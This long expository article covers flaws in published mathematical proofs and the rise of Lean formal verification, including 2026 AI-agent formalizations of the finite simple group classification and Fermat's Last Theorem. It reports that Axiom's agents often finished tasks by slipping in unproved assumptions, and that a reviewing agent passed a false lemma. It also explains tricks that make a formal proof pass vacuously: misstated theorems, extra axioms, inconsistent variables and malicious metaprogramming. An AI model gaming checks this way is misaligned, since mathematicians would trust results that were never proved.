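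From 1993 on, several groups studied Voevodsky's paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing anything wrong. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the subject while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. It was only then that Voevodsky discovered that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for every application, and published the corrected argument in 2006. Even so, he wrote that the story "got me scared".

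His other mistake was a false theorem. In 1991 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a proof of Alexander Grothendieck's idea that a space can be described by an algebraic structure called an ∞-groupoid. This structure consists of the points of the space, the paths between points, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations between those, and so on. Grothendieck's idea was that it captures everything about the space that survives continuous deformation. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that a "strict" ∞-groupoid, in which the rules for combining paths and deformations hold exactly, was enough.

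In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that the strict version loses information even about an ordinary sphere. His paper, *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, starts from a short calculation. Take the path that stays at one point, and let a and b be two deformations of this path to itself. One can combine them side by side, as a·b, or one after the other, as a∘b. In the strict version, the two operations obey the rule

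(a·b)∘(c·d) = (a∘c)·(b∘d).

Let e be the deformation that does nothing. Then

a∘b = (a·e)∘(e·b) = (a∘e)·(e∘b) = a·b,

and also

a∘b = (e·a)∘(b·e) = (e∘b)·(a∘e) = b·a.

So a·b and b·a are exactly equal in the strict version. In a real space, turning a·b into b·a takes a further deformation, and on the sphere that deformation carries information that the strict version cannot store.

Simpson proved that if two of the propositions in the 1991 paper were true, its main conclusion was false, but he could not say which step was wrong. Readers knew only that one of the two papers contained an error. Kapranov and Voevodsky had considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply, and Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013. Other mathematicians stopped using it, but nobody challenged him publicly. He blamed their silence on a system of trust based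 on reputation, since he and Kapranov both had strong reputations by 1998.

Voevodsky later told the journalist Siobhan Roberts that he and Kapranov had proved the claim in all the difficult cases but never checked the simple one, where it was false (*In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*, Nautilus, 2015). Even then, nobody could confidently identify the faulty line until Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, traced the mistake to one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4 and gave a counterexample to that sentence. The paper also used different definitions to prove a version of the main result from the first half of the 1991 argument, which placed the fatal mistake in the second half.

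Voevodsky started looking for a practical proof assistant around 2000 because the work he wanted to do next was more complicated than anything he had got wrong. He estimated that mathematics is 5 percent insight and 95 percent checking oneself, and he did not expect other people to check the new work carefully. The 2013 discovery came after he had turned to computers, and he told Roberts it was "like a little present for me, to make my argument stronger". By 2014 he was doing his mathematics in a proof assistant, and he predicted in the lecture slides *Univalent Foundations* (2014) that such software would "become the norm".

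Two errors in about 60 papers is a good record compared with Lamport's count, which found an error in a third of papers. But probably few people checked the other 58 or so as closely as Deligne checked the lectures.

### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, whose density is π/√18, or about 74 percent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) describes the proof and its later history.

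The proof divides space into cells around the centers of the balls so that the conjecture follows from a claim about one ball and its immediate neighbors. A counterexample to this claim would be an arrangement of neighbors around some ball. Hales and Ferguson represented such arrangements as networks drawn in the plane, and proved that the network of any counterexample must have certain properties. One computer program listed every network with those properties, and a second ruled out each one by showing that no balls could satisfy the required distances. A third proved the inequalities used throughout the argument. The text was about 300 pages long.

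The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. They worked for years until, in Hales's words, they "became exhausted and quit". The panel reported in 2003 that it was 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not verify all the computer calculations. The journal published the full proof nearly eight years after submission, and *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017) states that it did so "without complete certification from the referees". The editors also adopted a policy that referees need not check the computer part of such a proof line by line and instead examine how the authors guarded against errors.

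The panel that refereed Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had many more members than a journal normally assigns, and it spent years on the job. But the referees could not redo the computer calculations by hand. Readers also had reason to doubt a new proof because Wu-Yi Hsiang had claimed one around 1990, and Hales had published counterexamples to parts of it.

Hales announced the Flyspeck project in January 2003 to formalize the entire proof, in his words "to bypass the referees". His team chose a proof assistant called HOL Light. Its formal statement of the conjecture is short. Give every ball radius 1, and let V be the set of their centers. For every packing V there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number of centers within distance r of the origin is at most

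πr³/√18 + cr².

Each unit ball has 1/r³ of the volume of a ball of radius r, so dividing the number of balls by r³ gives the density, up to the effect of balls that cross the boundary. The bound becomes π/√18 + c/r, and the second term approaches zero as r grows. Hales kept volume out of the statement so that readers would have fewer definitions to trust.

When Hales wrote out the paper's original method of cutting up space in full detail, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a different method that shortened the text but required longer computer calculations, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi divided up the lemmas and finished in 2014. The proof scripts run to about half a million lines, and Hales estimates that the project took 20 work years. A laptop can recheck the main part in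 about five hours, but checking the inequalities takes about 5,000 hours of processor time. Three separate groups, including an anonymous referee, reran everything.

### A theorem its author did not quite trust

Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, had a shorter proof that nobody had objected to, but he suspected that nobody had read it.

Scholze and Dustin Clausen had been developing condensed mathematics, a replacement for the standard theory of topological spaces that makes it easier to do algebra with them. To include the real numbers, they needed a difficult theorem, which says that a family of groups measuring obstructions, called Ext groups, are all zero in a certain setting. Scholze spent much of 2019 on the proof and wrote it down, but he said in a blog post that he still had "small lingering doubts" (quoted in Commelin, 2023). Study groups around the world were working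 through the theory, but as far as Scholze knew, all of them had stopped before this proof. Later authors would use the theorem without checking its proof, so a mistake might never be found.

Johan Commelin, a mathematician and Lean user, was interested in formalizing Scholze's theorem but worried that the work would get little recognition. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that after two years he might emerge to hear that everybody already knew the theorem was true, because Scholze had proved it. So he asked Scholze to say publicly that the check was worth doing. Scholze posted his challenge on December 5, 2020, under the title "Liquid Tensor Experiment".

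The Lean community wrote the theorem as a few lines of Lean ending in `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, and then worked to replace the placeholder with a proof. Most of the work was in building the mathematics those lines relied on. For instance, the library did not yet contain Ext groups of condensed objects, so the team had to define them and prove their basic properties. Within about six months the team had verified the part of the argument that Scholze had doubted, and on July 14, 2022 it finished the whole theorem, confirming that his proof was right.

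Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who hosted Scholze's post on his blog, worried about proofs that only a small circle could read. In talks from 2019 on, he argued that number theorists rely on arguments that experts know but have never written down, and on papers that have never appeared. One of his examples was a 2013 book by James Arthur that classifies a large family of objects in the theory of symmetry. Arthur's proof cites four of his own papers that were still in preparation. In 2018 George Boxer, Frank Calegari, Toby Gee and Vincent Pilloni used the classification in a major theorem and warned readers that those four papers had not appeared publicly.

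A referee can do little to check an argument that is not in the manuscript. In Lean, the missing argument would be marked with `sorry`, and Lean would flag every result that depended on it. Here the ordinary process eventually worked. In 2024, Hiraku Atobe, Wee Teck Gan and four colleagues proved the results that the missing papers were supposed to contain, leaving Arthur's classification dependent on only one other unproved statement.

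### The abc conjecture

Expert reading did eventually settle what was wrong with Voevodsky's theorem. It has not settled Mochizuki's 2012 proof of the abc conjecture.

The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a + b = c with no common factor. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product, 30, is smaller than c. Such cases are rare because they require numbers divisible by high powers of small primes. The conjecture is that for any exponent greater than 1, however close to 1, only finitely many such triples have c larger than the product raised to that exponent.

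Outside readers found one problem within weeks. nLab's *Mochizuki's proof of abc* reproduces a comment from September 2012 in which Vesselin Dimitrov, assuming two standard conjectures, gave an infinite family of counterexamples to a theorem in the fourth of Mochizuki's papers. Mochizuki acknowledged the problem and revised the paper.

The main dispute is about Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018 and left unconvinced. Mochizuki's argument uses many copies of the same mathematical object and keeps them apart. Scholze and Stix argued that one can identify the copies with one another without losing anything relevant, and that the argument then proves nothing useful. Mochizuki replied that their simplification removes the point of the theory, which is to keep the copies apart. In *Report on the Current Situation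 Surrounding Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) still treated their objection as a misunderstanding.

Publishing the 600-page proof changed few minds. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, takes a third position. He believes that the many distinct versions of arithmetic Mochizuki needs do exist, but that Mochizuki's starting theorem does not supply them in a usable, quantitative form. He offers his own theory to fill this gap, but neither Mochizuki nor Scholze has accepted it.

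Simpson could at least give an example of a space for which the 1991 theorem fails. Most number theorists expect the abc conjecture to be true, so they don't expect anyone to refute Mochizuki's proof with a counterexample, and the argument has to be judged on its steps. Each side says the other has misunderstood the same page. Wiles and Katz were in a similar position for a while, but Wiles came to agree that he couldn't justify the step.

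A formalization could break the deadlock, since the author would have to write out the disputed step in full or mark it as unproved with `sorry`. Mochizuki has started one. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), a progress report from April, presents Lean code for the step that leads to Corollary 3.12, but he describes the code as "skeletal", so it is an outline and not a checked proof. He presents formalization as a way to communicate the theory as well as to verify it. If the project succeeds, the argument will probably move to whether his definitions mean what he says they mean, which would be a much smaller question.

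### Objections from people who prefer readers

The best-known argument against formal proof predates all of these episodes. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem only after they have read its proof, explained it to colleagues, simplified it, generalized it and used it elsewhere, and the theorem has survived. They thought formal verifications were too long, shallow and dull for anyone to treat this way, and so could not earn the same trust. They were criticizing attempts to prove computer programs correct, but their argument applies to mathematics too.

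Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, once announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. A third proof then supported the Americans. De Millo and his coauthors cited this as evidence that the mathematical community decides what is true by weighing results over time. One could equally conclude that reading had failed, because two motivated teams of experts couldn't find a mistake that had to be there and that a formal check would have caught.

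De Millo and his coauthors' argument is right about famous theorems, which many people do rework. It is weaker for the ordinary paper, which one person referees and hardly anyone studies afterward. Even in Voevodsky's paper, which groups studied in seminars for years, a bad lemma went unnoticed until he lectured on it. Formal proofs also need less reading than they supposed, because people only have to examine the formal statement and the kernel, which gets plenty of scrutiny because everybody uses the same one. They made a good point that a program's specification can be as long and confusing as the program, but the Kepler conjecture takes only a few lines to state. The statement of Scholze's theorem is harder to check, because a reader has to trust the definitions behind it.

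William Thurston, another Fields medalist, raised a different objection in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are a means to it. He conceded that people are not very good at checking formal correctness, but thought that they are good at detecting weaknesses in an argument, and that mathematics is reliable because people think critically about ideas. Formal proofs, he wrote, were "out of reach and mostly irrelevant". He thought the computer proof of the four-color theorem made people uncomfortable because they mostly believed the theorem and wanted to know why it was true.

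John Conway, who had enjoyed working on both that problem and Kepler's, told Roberts that he was not interested in a proof by computer because "I prefer to think". In both proofs the computer did calculations that nobody could follow. A formalization instead starts from an argument that a person already has, and it can help them understand that argument better. Scholze wrote in 2021 that he had not understood why his own proof worked until the Lean team had to formalize some geometry it depended on. He then saw that the key step turns a difficult problem about real numbers into an easier one about whole numbers. Hales also ended up with a simpler text than the one he started with.

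According to Quanta Magazine (2015), many mathematicians still thought that translating proofs for a computer was not worth the effort. Flyspeck, for example, took 36,000 hours for 300 pages of text, assuming a work year of 1,800 hours. That is 120 hours a page, while a typical referee spends half an hour a page. The comparison is a little unfair, because the team also verified three computer programs and built much of its own library. But a good deal of the time went on tedious work, such as searching for the names of lemmas, and Hales recorded about ten thousand of his own searches.

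AI has changed this quickly. In July 2026 a mathematician received a 12-page counterexample that an AI model had found, and replied that he did not read informal mathematics written by AI. He asked for a Lean version, and another model wrote one of 1,076 lines within four hours, or about 20 minutes per page of the original. He needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement used only definitions from Mathlib and that the proof compiled on his laptop. This was a favorable case because Mathlib already contained the concepts, but harder theorems have followed, including the 40 *Annals* theorems that had computer-checked proofs by October 2026.

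Thurston's objection has also become more forceful as formalization has become easier. A group of Lean users had spent years formalizing Maryna Viazovska's theorem on the densest packing of balls in eight dimensions, partly to write code that other people could learn from and build on. In 2026 the company Math Inc used AI to finish first, in about 200,000 lines of code. Lean's kernel accepts the code, but critics complained that nobody had audited it or organized it for reuse, and that few people would want to now that the theorem had been formalized.

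## What did computers find when they rechecked accepted proofs?

Formalizing a published proof amounts to refereeing it again, often decades later, and it sometimes reveals a step that doesn't work. Until recently, each formalization covered a single theorem. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced one that covered half a century of work in group theory.

### The longest proof in mathematics

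A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone without leaving the collection. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the example of a cube, which has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups much as whole numbers break down into primes. The cube's group breaks down into three groups of two elements and one group of three elements (2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24). The 60 rotations of a regular icosahedron form a group that doesn't break down any further, so it is a simple group.

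The classification theorem lists every finite simple group: the cyclic groups with a prime number of elements, the alternating groups (the even rearrangements of five or more objects), sixteen infinite families called groups of Lie type, and 26 sporadic groups that belong to no family. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. The hardest part was proving that the list is complete.

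About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In an early part of it, a 255-page paper from 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every non-cyclic finite simple group has an even number of elements. Such a group must contain an involution, an element that has an effect when applied once and none when applied twice. Richard Brauer had already proposed identifying simple groups by their involutions, and Daniel Gorenstein drew up a 16-step program in 1972. In 1983 he announced that the classification was complete.

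The classification of finite simple groups was announced as complete in 1983, but nobody had finished the case of the quasithin groups, which roughly resemble matrix groups of small size over number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Geoffrey Mason had written a long manuscript on them but never completed or published it. Mathematicians could therefore cite a theorem that had no complete proof for 21 years, until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages. In 2008, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon dealt with another case, which earlier authors had overlooked because of a miscalculation about one of the sporadic groups.

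Aschbacher, one of the people who knew the proof best, thinks nobody can write a very long and complicated argument without making errors, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Solomon had more confidence in the list of simple groups itself. He told Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, that if somebody found a new simple group, "a lot of us will be somewhat embarrassed". By then he, Gorenstein and Richard Lyons had spent years on a "second-generation" proof, which they expected to fill about ten volumes.

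Formalizing the whole classification of finite simple groups looked out of reach. A team led by Georges Gonthier spent six years formalizing one part, the Feit–Thompson theorem. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) gives 2012 as the year they finished. In *Formal verification*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Dowd (2014) thought that checking the quasithin part alone would be "a daunting task". Ten years later, a contributor to Lean Zulip (2024), the Lean community's chat forum, called it hopeless for humans because of the length, but thought it would suit AI because the arguments need much less machinery than Fermat's Last Theorem.

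### How Axiom's agents rechecked it

Axiom's staff divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and dozens of AI agents started on them on October 2, 2026. The fullest account is in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). Some agents broke theorems into parts, some looked for existing results, and others wrote or reviewed Lean code. Early on, agents often completed a task by adding an assumption that nobody had proved. Lean accepted the reasoning because it was valid given the assumption, and the team had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on such assumptions.

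By October 10 the agents had proved that the Monster is simple. Three days later, progress had slowed to one task a day for the whole swarm. The remaining problems contained many smaller ones, so the team had to split them up again and make each agent explain how its pieces would combine. The full proof took 24 days and about 43.1 million lines of Lean, of which about 1.2 million came from an earlier project on the same theorem.

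Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report on the project's own site, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, that Lean's kernel has checked every logical step. People outside Axiom still have to confirm that the definitions match those group theorists use.

The agents logged hundreds of problems in the published papers. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing hypotheses. Axiom also counts 34 "noteworthy deviations", places where the formal proof had to depart from the published record. One was in Aschbacher and Smith's repair of the quasithin gap. A lemma there equates two quantities, but for SL₂(5), a group of 120 matrices, one of them is 1 and would have to be 2 for the equation to hold. Replacing the equality with an inequality makes the lemma true. But a later argument had used the equality, so the team also had to extend an earlier part of the proof to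 cover the affected cases.

### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most serious flaw was in John Walter's 1986 proof of a theorem about centralizers. The centralizer of an involution t consists of the elements that commute with t, meaning that applying one of them before or after t has the same effect. Brauer planned to identify a simple group from the centralizers of its involutions.

In *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, Cook (2026) defines O(G), for any finite group G, as the largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. A normal subgroup is one that can be factored out when breaking the group down. G is unbalanced if it has an involution t for which O(C) is not contained in O(G), where C is the centralizer of t.

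Alternating groups can be balanced or unbalanced. In the alternating group on five objects, every involution swaps two pairs, for instance 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Its centralizer has only four elements, so O of the centralizer contains just the identity, and the group is balanced. In the alternating group on seven objects, the same involution leaves 5, 6 and 7 alone, so cycling those three commutes with it. The two cycles and the identity form a normal subgroup of the centralizer with three elements, so O of the centralizer contains more than the identity. The whole group is simple and has an even number of elements, so O of the whole group contains only the identity, and the group is unbalanced.

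The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies the unbalanced groups. Mathematicians can then treat those separately and assume any other group is balanced, which makes its centralizers much easier to handle.

Walter's proof works with a certain family of simple groups. It assumes that when a suitable involution acts on a group in the family, the simple group inside the centralizer is also in the family. The agents found counterexamples, including PSL₂(49).

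PSL₂(q) is the group of 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 and entries from the number system with q elements, where a matrix and its negative count as the same. The system with 49 elements contains the system with 7. Raising every entry of a matrix to the seventh power gives a symmetry of PSL₂(49). Doing this twice raises every entry to the 49th power, which changes nothing in this system, so the symmetry is an involution. The entries it leaves unchanged are those in the smaller system, and the simple group inside its centralizer is PSL₂(7). Walter had left PSL₂(7) out of the family because 7 is a Mersenne prime, one less than a power of 2.

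PSL₂(7) was probably left out for a sound reason. The centralizer of an involution has 8 elements in PSL₂(7), so it has no odd part, while in PSL₂(49) it has 48 elements and an odd part of 3. The mistake was forgetting that the operation could lead back to the excluded group. PSL₂(49) has 58,800 elements, which is tiny for this subject, and checking it would have exposed the problem, but apparently nobody did so for 40 years.

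Switching to the second-generation proof would have required Axiom's team to formalize a large amount of new material, so they consulted Lyons and Solomon instead. A theory Solomon published in 1976 suggested another way to prove the theorem, and the agents used it to state and prove a new result, "Preservation of simple tops". Roughly, the result is that under the right conditions a certain simple group survives when one passes between related subgroups. Combined with known theorems, it gives the part of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that the classification needs. Axiom published the argument as a 35-page paper.

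After the project was finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter proof that uses only first-generation methods and doesn't need the new result. The flaw was therefore less of a threat to the classification than it seemed, since the classification's original authors already had the tools to prove the theorem correctly.

Thirty-four deviations in 15,000 pages is about one per 440 pages. If each were in a different article, they would affect about 7 percent of the articles, far below the third that Lamport found in Bergman's reviews. But the two figures measure different things, because Bergman read the authors' proofs, while an agent only needs some proof of each statement. If a paper proves a true lemma badly and the agent proves it another way, the bad proof may go unnoticed, so 34 is better read as a minimum.

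### Smaller audits

Gouëzel's check of the Morse lemma was on a more ordinary scale, covering a single journal article. The lemma is about hyperbolic spaces, which curve like a saddle at every point. In such a space, a path that is never much longer than it has to be must stay close to the shortest path, within a limit that doesn't depend on the path's length. This is false in a flat plane. Someone who walks along two equal sides of a right-angled triangle never covers more than about 1.41 times the direct distance between any two points of the walk, yet the corner can be as far from the third side as one likes if the triangle is big enough.

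In 2013 Vladimir Shchur published a proof of the best possible form of this limit. Sébastien Gouëzel found a gap in the proof while formalizing the subject in Isabelle. The two then wrote a new proof, published in 2019, which showed that Shchur's theorem was correct, and Gouëzel checked the new argument in Isabelle.

A more alarming case came up in 2024 during Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem at Imperial College London. While translating material on divided powers, Antoine Chambert-Loir found that the standard construction relied on a false lemma by Norbert Roby. Divided powers are a substitute for xⁿ/n!, an expression that is essential in calculus but makes no sense in number systems where n! is zero. One can sometimes define an operation that obeys the same rules without dividing, and the widely used theory of crystalline cohomology depends on doing so.

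The proof was about 60 years old, according to the headline of New Scientist's *Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof* (2024). Specialists repaired the argument, so the theory survived, but no one had found the false lemma in decades of use.

The audit of a 2006 physics paper had a different result. The physicists Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel had studied an extension of the Standard Model of particle physics with a second Higgs doublet, a set of fields like the one that gives rise to the Higgs boson. The scalar potential gives the energy for each value of the Higgs fields, and it is stable if the energy cannot fall without limit. The physicists' paper gave a condition that they believed was necessary and sufficient for stability.

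While formalizing the paper, Joseph Tooby-Smith constructed an unstable potential that satisfies the condition and verified the counterexample in Lean, the news site Machine Herald (2026) reports. He had expected the work to be routine. The counterexample shows that the condition is not sufficient for stability, but not whether it is necessary. A physicist who relied on the condition could have accepted a model whose energy has no lowest value.

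Stability conditions are easy to get wrong, because an energy can have a lowest value in every direction and still have none overall. A toy example is V = t⁴K² − tK. For any fixed nonzero t, V has a lowest value of −1/(4t²), and for t = 0, V is always 0. But as t approaches 0, the lowest value falls without limit.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic reported no error in the published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when it announced its formalization of the theorem in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a team of Claude agents finished the work in about eleven days, and people wrote none of the mathematics or Lean code except the one-line statement of the goal. The formalization has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. Two outside checking programs accepted it, including an independent rewrite of Lean's kernel.

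The agents formalized a proof that had already been corrected. Buzzard's post *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, identifies it as a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor of the argument that replaced Wiles's first manuscript. Number theorists had studied that argument for three decades. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the formalization.

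Even so, it checked a great deal that no referee of the 1995 papers had to check. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, gives the length of the published proof as 129 pages. That proof relied on many earlier results, including a 1977 theorem by Barry Mazur, another by Langlands and Tunnell, and Ribet's theorem of 1990. A referee can accept such results as cited, but the agents had to prove what they used.

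However, they proved each of these theorems only in the special cases that the argument needs. The project's documentation includes a warning against citing the Lean versions as formalizations of the general theorems. An error in Ribet's general theorem that didn't affect the special case would have gone unnoticed. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compared parts of the code with the papers they came from. One AI agent reported the differences, and another checked that report against both texts. Many intermediate results differed in scope or wording from the originals, but none of the differences Asher examined established an error in the literature or in Lean.

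The false statements that turned up were ones the agents had written themselves. Other agents usually checked whether a new lemma was true as written before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, a reviewing agent admitted that it had passed a false one. Before anyone had started on a proof, another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer "had argued instead of computed". On the ninth day, another statement turned out to be false, and less than three hours later the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it.

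Roby's lemma was accepted for about 60 years before anyone noticed that it was false, whereas a false lemma in a formal project only wastes time. The errors found also depend on which proof a project follows. Chambert-Loir ran into Roby's lemma through the Imperial project on Fermat's Last Theorem, which follows a more modern proof than the one Anthropic's agents used.

### Theorems hold up better than their proofs

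| Published result | Published | Rechecked | What the check found | Kind of flaw | Fate of the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification papers, minor problems | Mostly 1955–2004 | 2026 | Hundreds of small mistakes | Mostly misprints and missing hypotheses | True |
| Walter, Unbalanced Group Theorem | 1986 | 2026 | False assumption about a family of groups | Repairable flaw | True, by another route |
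| Aschbacher and Smith, lemma on quasithin groups | 2004 | 2026 | "Equal" in place of an inequality | Repairable flaw | Lemma false as written; main theorem true |
| Shchur, Morse lemma | 2013 | Reported 2019 | Gap in the proof | Repairable flaw | True, with a new proof |
| Roby, lemma on divided powers | 1960s | 2024 | False lemma | Repairable flaw | The theory built on it survived |
| Maniatis and colleagues, Higgs potential | 2006 | 2026 | Condition not sufficient | False theorem | False as stated |
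| Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, Fermat's Last Theorem | 1995 | 2026 | No error reported | None | True |

In four of these cases, somebody had to replace a mathematical claim or argument, but the main theorem still held. Only the physics paper had a false main result. Similarly, most of the flawed papers in Lamport's count contained no incorrect result.

One explanation, which is also a modest defense of refereeing, is that later use supports a theorem even when its published proof is bad. The Unbalanced Group Theorem could be proved with tools from the 1970s, and decades of use supported the results built on Roby's lemma. A condition from a single physics paper had no such support when its proof failed. If this explanation is right, a referee's judgment that an important theorem is true deserves more trust than their judgment that its proof is correct, and neither deserves much trust for an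 obscure paper.

But the cases above are a poor sample. Nobody can complete a formal proof of a false theorem, so any list of completed formalizations contains only true theorems. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists the four-color theorem, the Feit–Thompson theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem, among others. All of them survived, but that is little evidence of how often an attempt fails. Measuring that would require counting abandoned attempts, including those people gave up for lack of time.

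People have mostly formalized famous theorems, whose proofs many readers had already worked through, and they often start from a later, cleaner exposition instead of the original paper. Both habits make the literature look more reliable than it is. Publicity makes it look worse, because New Scientist reports an error in a proof that a well-known theory depends on, while a formalization that finds nothing wrong with an ordinary lemma gets no attention.

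This affects the 50 *Annals* papers that Browning and colleagues studied less, because the team chose the list first and then reported what happened to each paper. Ten of the theorems still lacked a formal proof in October 2026, which doesn't mean they are false.

Checking a whole body of work also leaves less room for choosing which results to check. In November 2026 Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* reports roughly 7,500 pages of text and 16 million lines of code. But hundreds of mathematicians have contributed to the project over two decades, so it has had far more readers than most papers. Computers have still done the least checking on typical articles, which have one referee and a handful of readers.

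## What can still be wrong with a computer-checked proof?

When Lean accepts a proof, people don't have to check that each step follows from the previous ones, but they still have to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, find out what the proof assumes, and decide whether to trust the software. In 2026, people found mistakes in AI-written formal statements and in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs.

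### A statement that is true on a technicality

The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, such as 11 and 17. Put another way, for every number N there is a p that is greater than N and prime, with p + 2 also prime. A careless author might write this in Lean as follows:

```
theorem twin (N : Nat) : ∃ p : Nat, p > N → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime :=
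  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero N)⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and". The second line is a complete proof, and it contains no number theory. The statement has an arrow, meaning "if ... then", after p > N, where the conjecture needs "and". Proving it therefore only requires a p such that, if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are prime. The proof uses p = 0, which is never greater than N. In logic, an "if ... then" with a false condition counts as true.

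A misstatement can also turn a true theorem into a false statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard gives a one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ is never cⁿ for whole numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This version is false because Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, but nobody can prove it, so an author who tries will notice the mistake. An author looking for a counterexample would not notice, because Lean would accept a proof that the statement is false.

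In February 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a Lean formalization can give extremely high confidence in a proof, but he warned of two possible kinds of failure if an AI wrote the formalization without supervision from a Lean expert. The formal statement may contain a subtle error that makes it provable on a technicality, especially if an AI wrote the statement too. Or the proof may use malicious metaprogramming (code that runs inside Lean and builds definitions and proofs) or add axioms to Lean's standard three.

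An axiom in Lean is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Anyone can add one, even the theorem they are supposed to prove, but a single command lists the axioms behind any theorem. The command does not detect inconsistent variables placed before the theorem, a simple trick that Rute (2025) mentions in the Lean forum thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*. If these variables include a number assumed to be both less than 3 and at least 3, every conclusion follows without any added axiom.

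The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who claim to have a formal proof, covers more basic failures. One item is whether Lean compiles the file that contains the main theorem, since a project can build without errors even if Lean skips that file.

Some assumptions are deliberate and clearly marked. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence formalized an AI-found counterexample that settled a question of Paul Erdős. Its code proved the counterexample correct assuming a deep theorem of number theory, which nobody had formalized and whose proof takes more than 100 pages. A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used an AI model to produce a version without that assumption, in about 1.2 million lines. Both versions were correct, but only the second proved the result from Lean's axioms alone.

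### How much a person still has to read

The easiest statements to check use only definitions from Mathlib, which human experts have reviewed. Buzzard, who had once spent a week on the problem, accepted a 12-page counterexample in under five minutes after asking for a Lean version. It answered a question that Alexander Grothendieck had asked about 60 years earlier about group schemes, which generalize groups in algebraic geometry. In a group with four elements, applying any element four times has no effect, but the AI model found a group scheme of order 4 that breaks this rule.

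In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the forum user skybrian quotes an account of checking a Lean proof of a counterexample. The writer first scanned the file to make sure it held only theorems, because Lean is also a programming language and a malicious file could delete the files on his computer. He then compiled the proof and checked that the statement really claimed a counterexample. He did not read the argument, but wrote, "At this point I knew that we had a counterexample."

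Other statements take much longer to read. Researchers have proposed a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Problems. Mathlib lacks some of the definitions it needs, so the statement depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. Reading that code would take about 55 hours at 20 seconds a line, the pace at which Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians read short proofs. A typical referee spends about ten hours on a whole paper.

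According to Xena, the crucial definitions in Axiom's classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines. These include the sporadic groups, whose definitions nobody Buzzard had met claimed to have checked carefully. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the formal statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

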